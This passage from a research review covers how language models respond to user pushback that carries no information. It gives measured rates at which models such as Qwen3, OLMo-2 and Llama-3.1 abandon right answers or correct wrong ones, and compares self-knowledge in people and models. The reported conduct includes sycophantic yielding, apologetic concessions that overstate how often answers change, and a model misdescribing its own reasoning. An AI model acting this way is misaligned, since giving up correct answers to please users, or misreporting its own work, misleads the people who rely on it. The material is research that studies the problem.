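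*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes *unsupported yielding*, where a model drops a right answer although the user has offered no new information, from *rational updating*, where it corrects a wrong one after getting relevant evidence. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured what happens to right and wrong answers under exactly the same challenge. After every multiple-choice answer, the user expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure. This tells the model nothing, since the user doubts right and wrong answers alike. Lee varied how much the model could write (in tokens) before it answered again. MMLU and ARC are tests of academic knowledge and school science:

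| Model and test | Maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

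When the Qwen models could reason before answering, a challenge that carried no information improved their accuracy because it prompted them to work through the question again. If a model corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, challenges raise its accuracy only if that accuracy started below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Qwen3-4B started at 66% on MMLU, below its limit of 76%. OLMo-2 started at 77% on ARC, above its limit of 74%, and lost slightly, though the loss was small enough that it could be due to chance.

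Some of the abandoned answers were clear cases. Even with full replies, Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3% of the right answers in which it had been at least 90% confident. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) considers only questions that a model still answers correctly when the answer options are reordered. Pushback without content overturned 0.8% of these answers in Gemma-2-9B, 10.7% in Mistral-7B and 38.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. However, models tend to abandon their answers more often when they are wrong, as *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also reports. Something in them therefore usually varies with their chance of being right.

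A model's concessions can also overstate how often it changes its answer. On MMLU, OLMo-2 opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as an apology, but abandoned only 20% of its right answers.

### People and models compared

The fairest comparison would give people and models the same task, measure the relevant state separately from what they say about it, and include an outsider who sees the same behaviour. None of these studies does all three. The closest are the chatbot study, which gave people and models the same tasks but had no outsider, and the two tests of privileged access, which had outsiders but used different tasks for people and models. The experiments on responses to pushback included no human group facing the same questions and challenges.

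| Kind of access | People | Models | Is there a fair comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | More likely to object to a swapped picture when they were sure of their choice (Grassi and colleagues) | Stated confidence follows readiness to commit more than correctness (Kumaran) | No. Researchers can read a model's probabilities, but have no such measure for people |
| Grounds | Report their weights well and better than observers do (Morris and colleagues), but miss the effect of position (Nisbett and Wilson) | Can misdescribe their own arithmetic (Lindsey) | No. The tasks differ, and the arithmetic example has no human control group |
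| Reliability | Overconfident, but adjust after doing badly (Neuroscience News) | Overconfident, and four chatbots did not adjust (Neuroscience News) | Partly. The tasks were the same, but the study covers only four chatbots |
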